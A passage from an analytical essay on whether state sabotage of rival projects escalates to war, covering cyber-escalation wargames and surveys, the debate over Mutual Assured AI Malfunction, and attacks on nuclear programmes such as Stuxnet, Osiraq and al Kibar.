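For sabotage, the response options in the Atlantic Council survey are a bigger problem than their labels. The de-escalatory cyber options were to call publicly for limits on offensive cyber operations, warn of the risk of cyber escalation, work with social media firms to remove propaganda, and help industry protect its networks. None of these is an attack, so the survey can't show that wrecking a rival's computers would calm a crisis. Of the 651 people who wanted a proportional response and had cyber options, 363 chose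 to increase their own cyber defences and only 54 chose to deface websites. Real attacks appeared mainly among the escalatory options, where Russian respondents most often chose to attack the rival's nuclear command system.

The confrontation with Iran in 2019 is better evidence, since the United States carried out cyber operations against a real opponent, which did not respond with force. Valeriano and Jensen presented it within days as a model of crisis management. But Trump had already called off the air strikes, and might have done so without a cyber option. Iran also had no nuclear weapons and good reason to avoid a war with the United States. The calm was also short, and in January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani and Iran fired missiles at American troops in Iraq. Rocket attacks by Iran's allies had led to that clash, so it doesn't show that the cyber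 operations made matters worse, but it does suggest that they had only postponed the problem.

The pessimists don't dispute the Iranian case, which Healey and Jervis themselves use as an example of pressure release. Both camps accept that hacking can help two governments avoid a war if both want to. They disagree about what happens when one government thinks war is coming anyway.

### What the pessimists can show

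The pessimists have no example of such a case. Healey and Jervis support the escalation inversion with analogies, such as Pearl Harbor and the rush to mobilise armies before the First World War. They predict that cyber capabilities will eventually cause a major crisis, but they give no date, so years without one cannot disprove the prediction.

The Naval War College games only partly support the pessimists. Fischerkeller cites them because the players feared that cyberattacks would escalate. But this fear mostly made the players hold back, which counts against the escalation inversion's prediction that they would be tempted to hack first. The teams that Schneider and colleagues studied were readier to hack, perhaps because they had been promised a good chance of success, an assurance that rarely comes with real cyber weapons.

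Recent wars have not settled the question either. Russia's attack on Viasat's network on the day it invaded Ukraine fits the prediction that states will use cyberattacks early, but Russia had already decided to invade. When Israel bombed Iran in June 2025, the first major cyberattack came four days after the first air strikes. Cyberattacks did not turn a crisis into a war in either case. Buchanan and Cunningham warn in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) that a state could mistake spying for preparation for an attack, but they acknowledge that studies have found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, even during conflicts.

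Both camps are therefore short of evidence, and Valeriano (2020), in *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence*, admits that researchers know very little about how escalation works in cyberspace. This is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the optimists' findings to justify sabotage in a crisis. The pessimists need only show that escalation is a serious possibility, which they can do by deduction, but a government planning an attack would need cases or good experiments to conclude that escalation is unlikely.

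A useful experiment would let one team launch a destructive hack and another team, shown no labels, decide how to respond. Jensen and Banks's South China Sea game came close, because people played both sides and could react to each other. Both sides were less aggressive than expected. But Fischerkeller notes that there were only eight games, with three turns per player, and that the design could not show why the players were cautious.

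## The dispute over whether AI sabotage would stay contained

Strategists who write about AI sabotage have no incidents to count, so they reason from what a sensible government would do. Their dispute began in 2025, when Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Most of the dispute is about whether the threat of sabotage would deter states from racing to build superintelligence. The possibility that an attack would start a war comes up mainly as an objection, although MAIM would hardly be worth adopting if it did.

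### A ladder from spying to missiles

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that its rivals would foresee this and take serious risks to prevent it. They also think prevention would be fairly easy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give three reasons in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*: the leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. If these vulnerabilities lead a state to expect its bid for dominance to fail, it has little reason to make one.

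The proposal arranges the possible attacks as a ladder that rises from espionage, which shows a state how far its rival has got, to covert sabotage of training runs, then open cyberattacks on data centres, and finally physical attacks, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a last resort. They want states to improve their cyber options so that they have less need of missiles, since a government that can stop a rival's project only by bombing it may well do so.

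This is a plausible account of the attacker's choices, and players in Jensen and Valeriano's experiments did use cyber options in place of military ones. But it leaves out the victim's choices. The ladder also creates a difficulty, since a rival fears a minor hack mainly because something worse could follow. If Washington were certain that Beijing would never go beyond corrupting training data, American companies could budget for corrupted data and carry on. MAIM therefore works only if governments believe that sabotage might escalate, whereas strategists find the record of past cyber operations reassuring because it suggests that sabotage won't.

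Nuclear deterrence also relies on fear of a war that everyone hopes to avoid. But a nuclear power can go decades without firing a weapon, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja expect real attacks if a rival keeps racing. They say other states would gradually escalate their sabotage to show their discomfort and willingness to go further. If the rival still refused to negotiate, those states could "justifiably consider sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't name these steps, but only physical attacks are left on the escalation ladder. They doubt it would come to this, because they think a state that expected such a response would not make an all-out bid for dominance.

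Their better argument is that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its models. If so, the alternative to sabotage is war rather than peace, and sabotage looks attractive. That is a reason to hack a data centre instead of bombing it, but it doesn't make hacking safe, and it doesn't apply if that state was never going to attack.

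### Whether the victim would back down

The most explicit estimate comes from Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur, then breaks the argument into three claims:

- **70 percent:** China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
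- **60 percent, if so:** China attacks, and delays American AI development by at least six months.
- **60 percent, if both are true:** The United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance of the outcome that MAIM's proponents predict. The chance of a worse outcome, in which China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 percent. On these figures, the United States would refuse to back down after two in five effective campaigns of sabotage. Refusing would not necessarily lead to war, since the United States might protect its data centres better, hack back or simply carry on.

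Delaney treats the claims as largely independent, while noting that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. If Chinese leaders judged American resolve well, they would mostly attack when the United States was going to back down, and the figure of two in five would be too high. If they judged it badly, there would be no such reason to lower the figure. The estimate also covers more than hacking. Delaney includes hiring criminals to cut cables, assassinating researchers, and missile and even nuclear strikes among the possible attacks, but considers the most severe much less likely than a cyberattack. Delaney adds that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan, but this affects only how likely China would be to attack, not how Washington would respond.

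Delaney argues that the United States would back down because Americans care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world, and could achieve most of their aims in a world shared with China. China, on the other hand, would believe that its survival was at stake. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly argues that a state in this position might consider nuclear war a risk worth taking. If one government is defending its existence and the other only a chance of supremacy, the second has good reason to back down. This is probably the best argument that sabotage would stay contained.

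The difference in stakes disappears if the saboteur is also racing to develop AI, because the victim then has to fear that the lost months will leave it at its rival's mercy. Delaney expects the United States would probably escalate in that case, and China would have to offer limits on its own AI development to get a settlement. Containment would therefore depend on the saboteur restraining its own project visibly enough to convince the victim.

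The victim can also make threats. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore leave US data centres alone, preferring the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use nearly the same fact for the opposite purpose. They argue that deterrence can work without precise limits, because American generals have suggested they might answer a destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested that threat. But in this example the potential victim is the one deterring an attack. If vague nuclear threats have kept hackers from taking down the power grid, Washington could extend them to data centres, and a saboteur would then have to find out whether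 the threats were serious.

In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, one defender of MAIM accepts that threatening all-out retaliation would be a plausible but destabilising way for a state to escape the arrangement.

### Acting on a false alarm

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, made the best-known case against MAIM in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. They expected each side to watch the other's AI development with near paranoia, because nobody would know when the dangerous moment had come. The result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", as quoted by Mazarr in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

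They also doubted that the threat would deter anyone. A state that gives up its project ends up roughly where it would be if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can still be useful against a determined rival, by steering it away from the riskiest methods and forcing it to spend money on protection. This answers the objection about usefulness but increases the danger of escalation. Instead of rarely carrying out the threat, states would sabotage a determined rival repeatedly and with increasing severity.

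In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold focuses on what governments can observe. (Hendrycks is the magazine's editor-in-chief.) Spies can track chips and data centres, but these are an unreliable guide to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that owed much to better algorithms and needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Officials could just as easily overestimate a rival's progress. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, Washington mistakes this for a sprint to superintelligence and responds with sabotage, and China retaliates. A country would presumably be angrier about sabotage if it had not been racing.

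Arnold also describes how fear could lead two governments to attack. Each expects the other to strike if it thinks its rival is close to superintelligence, so each has a reason to strike first. The spying needed to prevent a mistaken attack could also provoke one, because a state that can monitor a rival's laboratory can often steal from it too.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself, and that governments would be just as poorly informed without MAIM. They propose to reduce the uncertainty with inspections, checks on where chips are, and talks about what each side would find intolerable. Their main warning sign is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which would give rivals time to act.

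MAIM's defenders are right that abandoning it would not make anyone better informed, but a government that has adopted a doctrine of sabotage and already broken into its rival's networks can act on a false alarm much faster than one that hasn't. Inspections would help, but rivals that trusted each other enough to allow them would have less need for sabotage.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare the time a state needs to detect and stop a dangerous project with its rival's "breakout time", the time the rival needs to get past the permitted level in secret. Sabotage can keep the peace only while the state can detect and stop the project before breakout. They rate the risk of war as high if states threaten to sabotage each other's projects, as high as if the US government raced to develop advanced AI itself, and higher than if private companies continued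 with light regulation. These ratings are their own judgements. They favour an international agreement to halt frontier AI over all three approaches.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also suggests, using a game model, that sabotage would be hard to avoid. In the model, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other does the same. Adding powerful new weapons and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. However, the model starts as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player always does better by not cooperating, so the conclusion depends on whether the two states really face those incentives. Once Root adds dangers that both states share, such as the misuse of AI, cooperation may become possible again.

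Mazarr now thinks the feared moment of decision may never come. He expects superintelligence to emerge in small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single advance would give a state absolute dominance. If so, a rival would have less reason to attack, and the victim would lose less from an attack. But Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and a government that wrongly believes a project is decisive may fight over it anyway.

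### If only missiles would work

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) considers what would happen if hackers and saboteurs could no longer get into leading AI projects. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks.) Governments may give these projects much better protection, and the projects may use their own AI systems to find and fix security flaws. Deterrence would then depend "solely on threatening ballistic attacks". A state might fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training its best model there, and risk a nuclear war.

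A state could run out of cyber options before AI projects become invulnerable to everyone, and one with weak hackers would do so sooner than the United States or China. Hackers might also get in but do too little damage to matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even countries with strong cyber forces have rarely achieved severe, targeted effects in wartime, which fits Maschmeyer's view that it is hard to make a cyberattack fast, severe and precise at once. Cyberattacks have probably seemed safe partly because they had so little effect, and a state that needs to stop a decisive project may find them inadequate for the same reason.

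Hendrycks and Khoja reply that current AI projects are easy targets, and that protecting them would take time and effort companies need to compete. They also want states to avoid protective measures that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney takes this logic further in a list of policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race. Under these policies, the United States would deliberately stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could use hacking rather than missiles, and would put data centres in remote places away from critical infrastructure.

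This is consistent but would be hard to carry out. Barnett and Scher explain that security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing the models, yet weak enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere. An American president would also have to justify leaving the country's most valuable technology open to Chinese hackers.

Researchers at RAND recommend the opposite. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict over AI by making American AI development more resilient. Mazarr recommends dispersing, concealing and protecting it, and having both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Better protection could prevent many attacks but make the remaining ones more dangerous. A rival with only moderate fears might give up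 on sabotage because it would gain little, but one that thought the project threatened its existence might turn to missiles, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear.

### A rehearsal in Washington and opinion in Beijing

Much of this debate treats China as the saboteur because the United States is ahead. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers the reverse. CNAS wants the US government to rehearse under what circumstances and by what means it might act against a Chinese AGI project. Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a former White House official, said at an online event that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures, including state-backed espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres.

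The think tank is asking Washington to rehearse an attack, not to launch one. It also wants diplomatic channels with China on AI, and it wants Washington to prepare to steal or copy AGI technology if China gets it first. In its view, AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, military power and influence. If that is right, Washington would have time to respond to a Chinese breakthrough and less reason to prevent one by force.

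An exercise could expose gaps in the plans, such as a hack that would take months to prepare or a decision that depended on evidence nobody could obtain. It would be more useful if one team played China without knowing what the American team intended. But American officials playing Chinese leaders would be guessing how Beijing would react to American sabotage, and the evidence is weakest on that question.

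Western accounts of Chinese opinion mostly suggest that Beijing does not yet see AI as a short race with a decisive winner. According to CNAS, AGI is becoming a higher priority in China but does not guide the AI community there as it does in Silicon Valley. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also concludes that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. Mazarr reports that most studies of official perceptions find that officials see a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more often sceptical that today's approach will lead to superintelligence.

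If these accounts are accurate, China currently has less reason than MAIM assumes either to sabotage an American project or to go to war over its own. But they describe opinions about AI, which are only indirect evidence of how Beijing would respond to an attack. American sabotage might also change those opinions, because Chinese officials who doubt that AGI would be decisive could reconsider once they saw what Washington was willing to do to stop China from building it.

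### Whether sabotage can deter if it stays secret

Secrecy poses another problem for MAIM. To deter a rival, a state has to make its threat known, and perhaps its attacks too. But governments may have overlooked past hostile acts partly because few people knew about them, as Carson argues about the Soviet pilots in Korea.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a state whoever is behind it. That is true up to a point, but they also say that a state can use early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line when other communication fails. The warning works only if the rival recognises the attack and knows who is objecting and to what. If a US project suffered a series of unexplained faults, its engineers would check their code, but the president would not learn that Beijing objected to fully automated AI research.

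Hidden sabotage can therefore delay a project but can't send a message. Whether sabotage is hidden or announced also affects which findings about past cyber conflict a proponent can use.

| Finding | If the saboteur announces the attack | If the saboteur hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks between rivals have almost never drawn armed force | Weak support, since attackers usually denied involvement or said nothing | Better support, though most cases were spying or brief disruption |
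| Governments may overlook covert acts to limit a war | No longer applies | Applies if few people find out |
| People want somewhat milder retaliation for hacks | Applies, since respondents knew about the attack | Matters only if the news gets out |
| Doubt about the attacker lowers support for retaliation | No longer applies | Applies, but less to rivals than to allies |
| Hacks tend to be slow or modest in effect | Still applies, and a warned victim will look for intruders | Applies, so the delay may be short |

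If a state announced its sabotage, the surveys would be the main remaining evidence that the conflict would stay contained, and the effect that Shandler and colleagues measured was small. But by explaining what it had done and what would make it stop, the state could reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation, because the victim would be less likely to mistake the attack for the start of a war.

But openly admitting the sabotage would make deliberate retaliation more likely. The victim's leaders could no longer pretend nothing had happened, and players in the CSIS games said an attacker's intentions mattered little to them. The saboteur might also have to prove its claim by revealing how it got in, which would let the victim shut it out.

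A state that hid its sabotage could rely on doubt about who was responsible and on the victim's freedom to keep quiet. But it would no longer be sending its rival a message, and it might delay the rival's AI project much less. Rendall and colleagues identify a further danger of clandestine cyberattacks: a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win. If a state had secretly corrupted the AI models that its rival's armed forces relied on, the rival would overestimate its own strength and might refuse a compromise that it would otherwise have accepted. The sabotage would then have contributed to a war, even though nobody would record that war as retaliation.

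A state might try to get the benefits of both by announcing a general threat and denying each attack. But the threat would make the denials less believable, especially if only one or two states could have carried out the attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials normally see a 1 percent chance that a serious fault in a training run is foreign sabotage, and the threat multiplies the odds by ten, raising the chance to about 9 percent. If a project had ten such faults a year, officials would then expect nearly one of them to be sabotage, even if none were. A public threat could therefore lead a victim to retaliate for an ordinary bug. A false claim could have a similar effect. Delaney notes that China could falsely claim to have planted malicious code in American models, and the United States might no longer trust them for sensitive work.

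The most promising version for a proponent is probably one in which the saboteur privately tells the rival's leaders what it did and what it wants, and both governments keep this from the public. The leaders would know where the limit was and could choose not to retaliate without looking weak. Neither the surveys nor the CSIS games tested such a message. It would also be hard to keep private, and if anyone at the sabotaged company leaked the truth, the president would have to explain both the foreign attack and the decision to conceal it.

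## What happened when states attacked projects they thought decisive

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for AI sabotage. Governments have often believed that a rival's nuclear weapons would permanently change the balance of power, and some have hacked, blown up or bombed the plants that might produce them. If victims respond more fiercely when the target matters more to them, we should see that pattern in these cases.

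Sabotage can have bad outcomes other than retaliation. The victim may speed up its project, with more money or fewer limits than before, or the attacker may decide that sabotage hasn't achieved enough and turn to force, as Russia did in Ukraine. Studies of cyber escalation mostly count retaliation, so they would miss both outcomes. A victim's extra effort may show up only years later, in inspectors' reports.

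All three may have happened to Iran, although the events are much better documented than their causes.

### Stuxnet and the broken centrifuges

Outsiders estimate the damage Stuxnet did at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment site, from counts that International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors made every few months. The inspectors counted cascades, which at Natanz were groups of 164 linked centrifuges. Centrifuges have fast-spinning rotors that slowly raise the share of the uranium isotope needed for reactor fuel or bombs.

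Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that installed centrifuges peaked at 8,692 in November 2009 and that by February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one part of the plant. They concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 machines, more than a tenth of the peak.

Stuxnet's code fits this damage well. It took over the devices that set the motors' speed and switched off the warnings to operators. For 15 minutes it drove the motors from their normal 1,064 hertz towards 1,410, close to the speed at which the aluminium rotors would fly apart. About 27 days later it slowed them down for 50 minutes, and after another 27 days it began again. An official had told the same institute in 2008 that Iran's centrifuges were designed to run at 1,064 hertz.

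The link between Stuxnet and the broken centrifuges at Natanz is an inference. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the devices Stuxnet was designed to target, and Iran's centrifuges often broke without sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA said as many as ten percent could fail in a year, which would be about 870 machines at the plant's peak. Stuxnet may therefore have added roughly a year's ordinary breakages in a few months. Iran's president admitted in November 2010 that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, while the head of its atomic agency said Iran had caught the virus before it did any harm.

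The attack had less effect on the project than one might expect from the number of broken machines. Six cascades in the damaged part of the plant were enriching uranium before and after the breakages, and the plant's output rose over the same three months. Output stayed far below the centrifuges' theoretical capacity, so Iran might have made more without the attack. The same institute later concluded, in a report quoted in the Iran Times, that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. It added that Iran might have had the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges, in which case losing 1,000 was a more serious setback than it looked. Even so, according to the Cato Institute, Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

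Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argues that Stuxnet may have helped Iran on balance. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), her reasons are that the worm exposed weaknesses Iran might otherwise have missed, and that Iran had more centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels after the worm was discovered than before. The first reason is plausible. But the increases don't show that Stuxnet made Iran speed up, because Iran already planned, years before the attack, to install about 50,000 centrifuges at Natanz.

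### How Iran responded

Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with open armed force, but many accounts treat two later cyber campaigns as its response. In August 2012, a malicious program wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. From late 2011 until 2013, floods of traffic repeatedly knocked American banks' websites offline. The US government indicted seven Iranians for the bank attacks in 2016 and said they had worked for companies serving the Iranian state.

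The motive is harder to establish than the authorship. Those who claimed responsibility for the bank attacks said they were protesting against an anti-Islamic video, and Iran denied involvement. Iran also had newer grievances than Stuxnet. In April 2012 malware had wiped computers at its oil ministry, and Western sanctions were cutting its banks and oil exports off from much of the world.

The best evidence on motive is a 2013 memo by the US National Security Agency, which The Intercept published two years later. According to the memo, intercepted communications showed that the bank attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector. Those activities could include sanctions and assassinations as well as Stuxnet. The memo also noted that Iran's oil industry had suffered a similar attack a few months before the one on Aramco. So there is a reasonably good case that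 the bank attacks were retaliation over the nuclear programme, and a weaker case that the Aramco attack was.

The bank attacks came more than a year after Stuxnet was discovered. Valeriano and Jensen looked for cyber responses within a year, so their method would miss these attacks even if they were a reply to Stuxnet. A longer window would include more retaliation, but also more attacks that had other causes.

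Iran may have reacted more violently to killings than to cyberattacks. Assassins killed four people linked to its nuclear programme between 2010 and 2012, and in February 2012 bombers attacked Israeli diplomatic staff in India and tried to do the same in Georgia. Israel blamed Iran, which denied it. If Israel was right, Iran responded to killings with bombings and to cyberattacks with cyberattacks, even though both the killings and the cyberattacks targeted its nuclear programme. This would support the view that the means of attack shapes the response, but it depends on two disputed readings of Iran's actions.

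### The damage at Natanz and the move to 60 percent

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and other powers to limit its enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. It gave up nearly all of its enriched uranium and removed about two thirds of its installed centrifuges, many more than Stuxnet had destroyed. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, so it was already expanding its programme again when the next sabotage came.

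In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Iranian officials called it sabotage, and press reports suggested that Israel was responsible and had used a planted bomb rather than a cyberattack. Iran began building a replacement underground within months. That November, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist Western governments regarded as the father of Iran's nuclear weapons research. Within days, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring uranium enrichment to 20 percent, far above the 3.67 percent limit in the 2015 nuclear deal.

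Natanz suddenly lost power on 11 April 2021. Iranian officials first said nothing had been harmed and later acknowledged damage to centrifuges, according to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. Albright told the same outlet that the centrifuges were probably the target. A plant can restore power quickly, but centrifuges have to slow down gradually, and some would break if main and backup power failed together. Accounts of the cause conflicted, and some blamed explosives, so the blackout may not have been a cyber operation.

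Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, a short technical step from the roughly 90 percent that bomb designers prefer. President Hassan Rouhani said the decision was a response to the sabotage. This is the clearest case in the Iranian record of a victim speeding up its program after an attack, because the decision came so soon after the sabotage and the government itself linked the two.

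But Iran also had a motive unrelated to the sabotage. Talks about restoring the 2015 agreement had opened in Vienna the week before, and enriching to 60 percent gave Iran more to bargain with, because it could offer to stop. Iran might have taken the step anyway, perhaps later in the year. Even if the sabotage was only a pretext, though, it made the decision easier to defend at home and abroad.

There may also have been armed retaliation. On the day of the announcement, someone attacked an Israeli-owned cargo ship off the United Arab Emirates and caused minor damage. Israeli officials blamed Iran. But Iran and Israel had been attacking each other's ships for some time, and an explosion had damaged an Iranian vessel in the Red Sea a week earlier. Nobody outside the two governments can say which incident, if any, prompted the attack.

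### From sabotage to air strikes

The IAEA estimated that in June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked on 13 June, and American bombers struck three nuclear sites nine days later. Albright and Faragasso judged in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* that the attacks had done massive damage and set the programme back significantly. An Irregular Warfare Initiative article on recent wars found no sign that cyberattacks had affected the fighting much.

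Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, starting on the first day. After the American strikes it also fired at a US base in Qatar, but gave warning and killed nobody. Iran had not responded with open armed retaliation to Stuxnet or to the damage at Natanz in 2020 and 2021, even though the project and one of the attackers were the same. It did so only when the attack was openly military, which makes this a strong example in support of the firebreak thesis.

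But the air strikes, unlike the earlier sabotage, killed senior commanders, nuclear scientists and hundreds of other people, and Israel announced them publicly. Iran's leaders couldn't play down the bombing of Tehran as they could a broken centrifuge hall. Iran tolerated deniable attacks on its nuclear programme much better than open war, but we can't tell from this comparison whether it would have tolerated a hack that set the programme back as far as the bombs did.

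It is also uncertain whether the failure of sabotage led to the air strikes. Israel and the United States turned to force after years of sabotage had failed to stop the programme, which fits the idea that attackers escalate when milder methods fail. But they also had other reasons. The agreement had collapsed, Iran's allies in Lebanon and Syria had suffered heavy defeats, and Iran and Israel had already exchanged missile fire twice in 2024.

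A more favourable reading is that sabotage postponed the war. American officials told The New York Times in 2012 that one purpose of Stuxnet was to persuade Israel that it needn't bomb Natanz. Fifteen years passed between the sabotage and the bombing, and an attacker might reasonably call that a success. However, the 2015 agreement accounts for some of those years, and nobody can know whether Israel would have attacked around 2010 without Stuxnet.

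Twelve days of bombing did not end the confrontation either, since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026. Observers can again only infer how much the nuclear programme contributed to that decision, compared with Iran's missiles and the attackers' hostility to its government.

The value of delaying an AI project would depend on how long the race lasted. If the dangerous period lasted only a year or two, a delay of a few months might be enough for the saboteur. If the delay were too short, the saboteur would have to choose between giving up and using force within months rather than after fifteen years, which would leave much less time to negotiate an agreement.

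### Iraq, Syria and North Korea

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Many took place during wars. The Allies raided a heavy water plant in occupied Norway because they thought Germany's bomb depended on it, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. We can learn little about escalation from these cases because the two sides were already fighting, so Israel's surprise raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 are more useful evidence.

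The raid on Iraq destroyed the French-built Osiraq (or Osirak) reactor and killed 11 people. Iraq did not strike back at the time. Libya wanted to bomb Israel's main nuclear facility in revenge and asked Iraq and the Soviet Union for help, but Fuhrmann writes that neither showed much interest. Iraq had an obvious reason, since it was in the first year of a long war with Iran.

But the raid may have made Iraq more determined to build a bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who worked from Iraqi sources, concluded in a 2011 study that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make nuclear weapons, without a firm decision or a proper programme. Afterwards Saddam Hussein set up a secret programme to make them. Without the reactor, Iraq had to rely on enriching uranium, which was slower and more difficult, and ten years later it still had no bomb. A government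 that lost its best data centre might react similarly, with a larger, better hidden project that took a less efficient route.

Syria did not retaliate after Israel destroyed its unfinished reactor at al Kibar, and it is not known to have restarted the project. It bulldozed the site, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. Israel stayed officially silent for more than ten years, partly so that Syria's president would not have to admit a humiliation and avenge it. This resembles the mutual silence that Carson describes in the Korean War, and it worked even though the attack was an air strike.

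North Korea is the only one of these targets that had nuclear weapons at the time. The New York Times reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon in 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile tests. Many launches then failed, including most tests of one medium-range missile. The Times cautioned that bad manufacturing or incompetence could also explain the failures. North Korea switched to a different type of engine and successfully tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017. It is not known to have answered the reported sabotage with force, and it may never have been sure that its tests were sabotaged.

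| Attack | Armed retaliation by the victim | The project afterwards | Later use of force by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike on Iraq, 1981 | None at the time | Lost its reactor, then grew in secret | Not by Israel |
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–10 | None in the open | Kept growing | Yes, in 2025 |
| Air strike on Syria, 2007 | None | Apparently ended | Not against a nuclear site |
| Damage at Natanz, 2020 and 2021 | Possibly one attack at sea | Moved underground and to 60 percent | Yes, in 2025 |
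| Reported sabotage of North Korean missiles, from 2014 | None known | Reached intercontinental range | No |

Most of the projects in this table continued or grew after they were attacked, and in Iran the attackers ended up at war. A researcher who counted only armed retaliation would still find the table reassuring, because governments did not always fight back, even when a project they cared about deeply was bombed. All of these outcomes matter to the question of whether sabotage leads to war, but the usual datasets would include at most the two cyber operations.

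Two operations are also too few to show that armed retaliation is rare. By the formula used earlier, the upper bound on its rate is 78 percent. The bound falls to 53 percent if the damage at Natanz in 2020 and 2021 is counted as two more cases and the ship attack is assumed to be unrelated.

### Why attackers accept the risk

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states from attacking. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive once it had them, and they were willing to accept serious consequences.

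A history of violent conflict between the two states was an especially strong predictor. Other researchers re-ran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data and code and got the same figure for violent conflict. This confirms the calculation, but not the judgements behind the data, such as what counts as seriously considering an attack.

The finding is about averages, but fear of the consequences has mattered in some important cases. Fuhrmann says the United States refrained from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. India never went ahead, partly because it worried about international condemnation. States do weigh the risks of attacking, but they may still attack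 if the threat seems grave enough.

If the same is true of AI, the belief that a project is decisive makes an attack on it more likely, however it affects the victim's response. RAND has some hypothetical evidence from exercises in which participants advise the American president during a crisis over AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the scenario *Two Moonshots*. The players first learned that China's leaders had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support.

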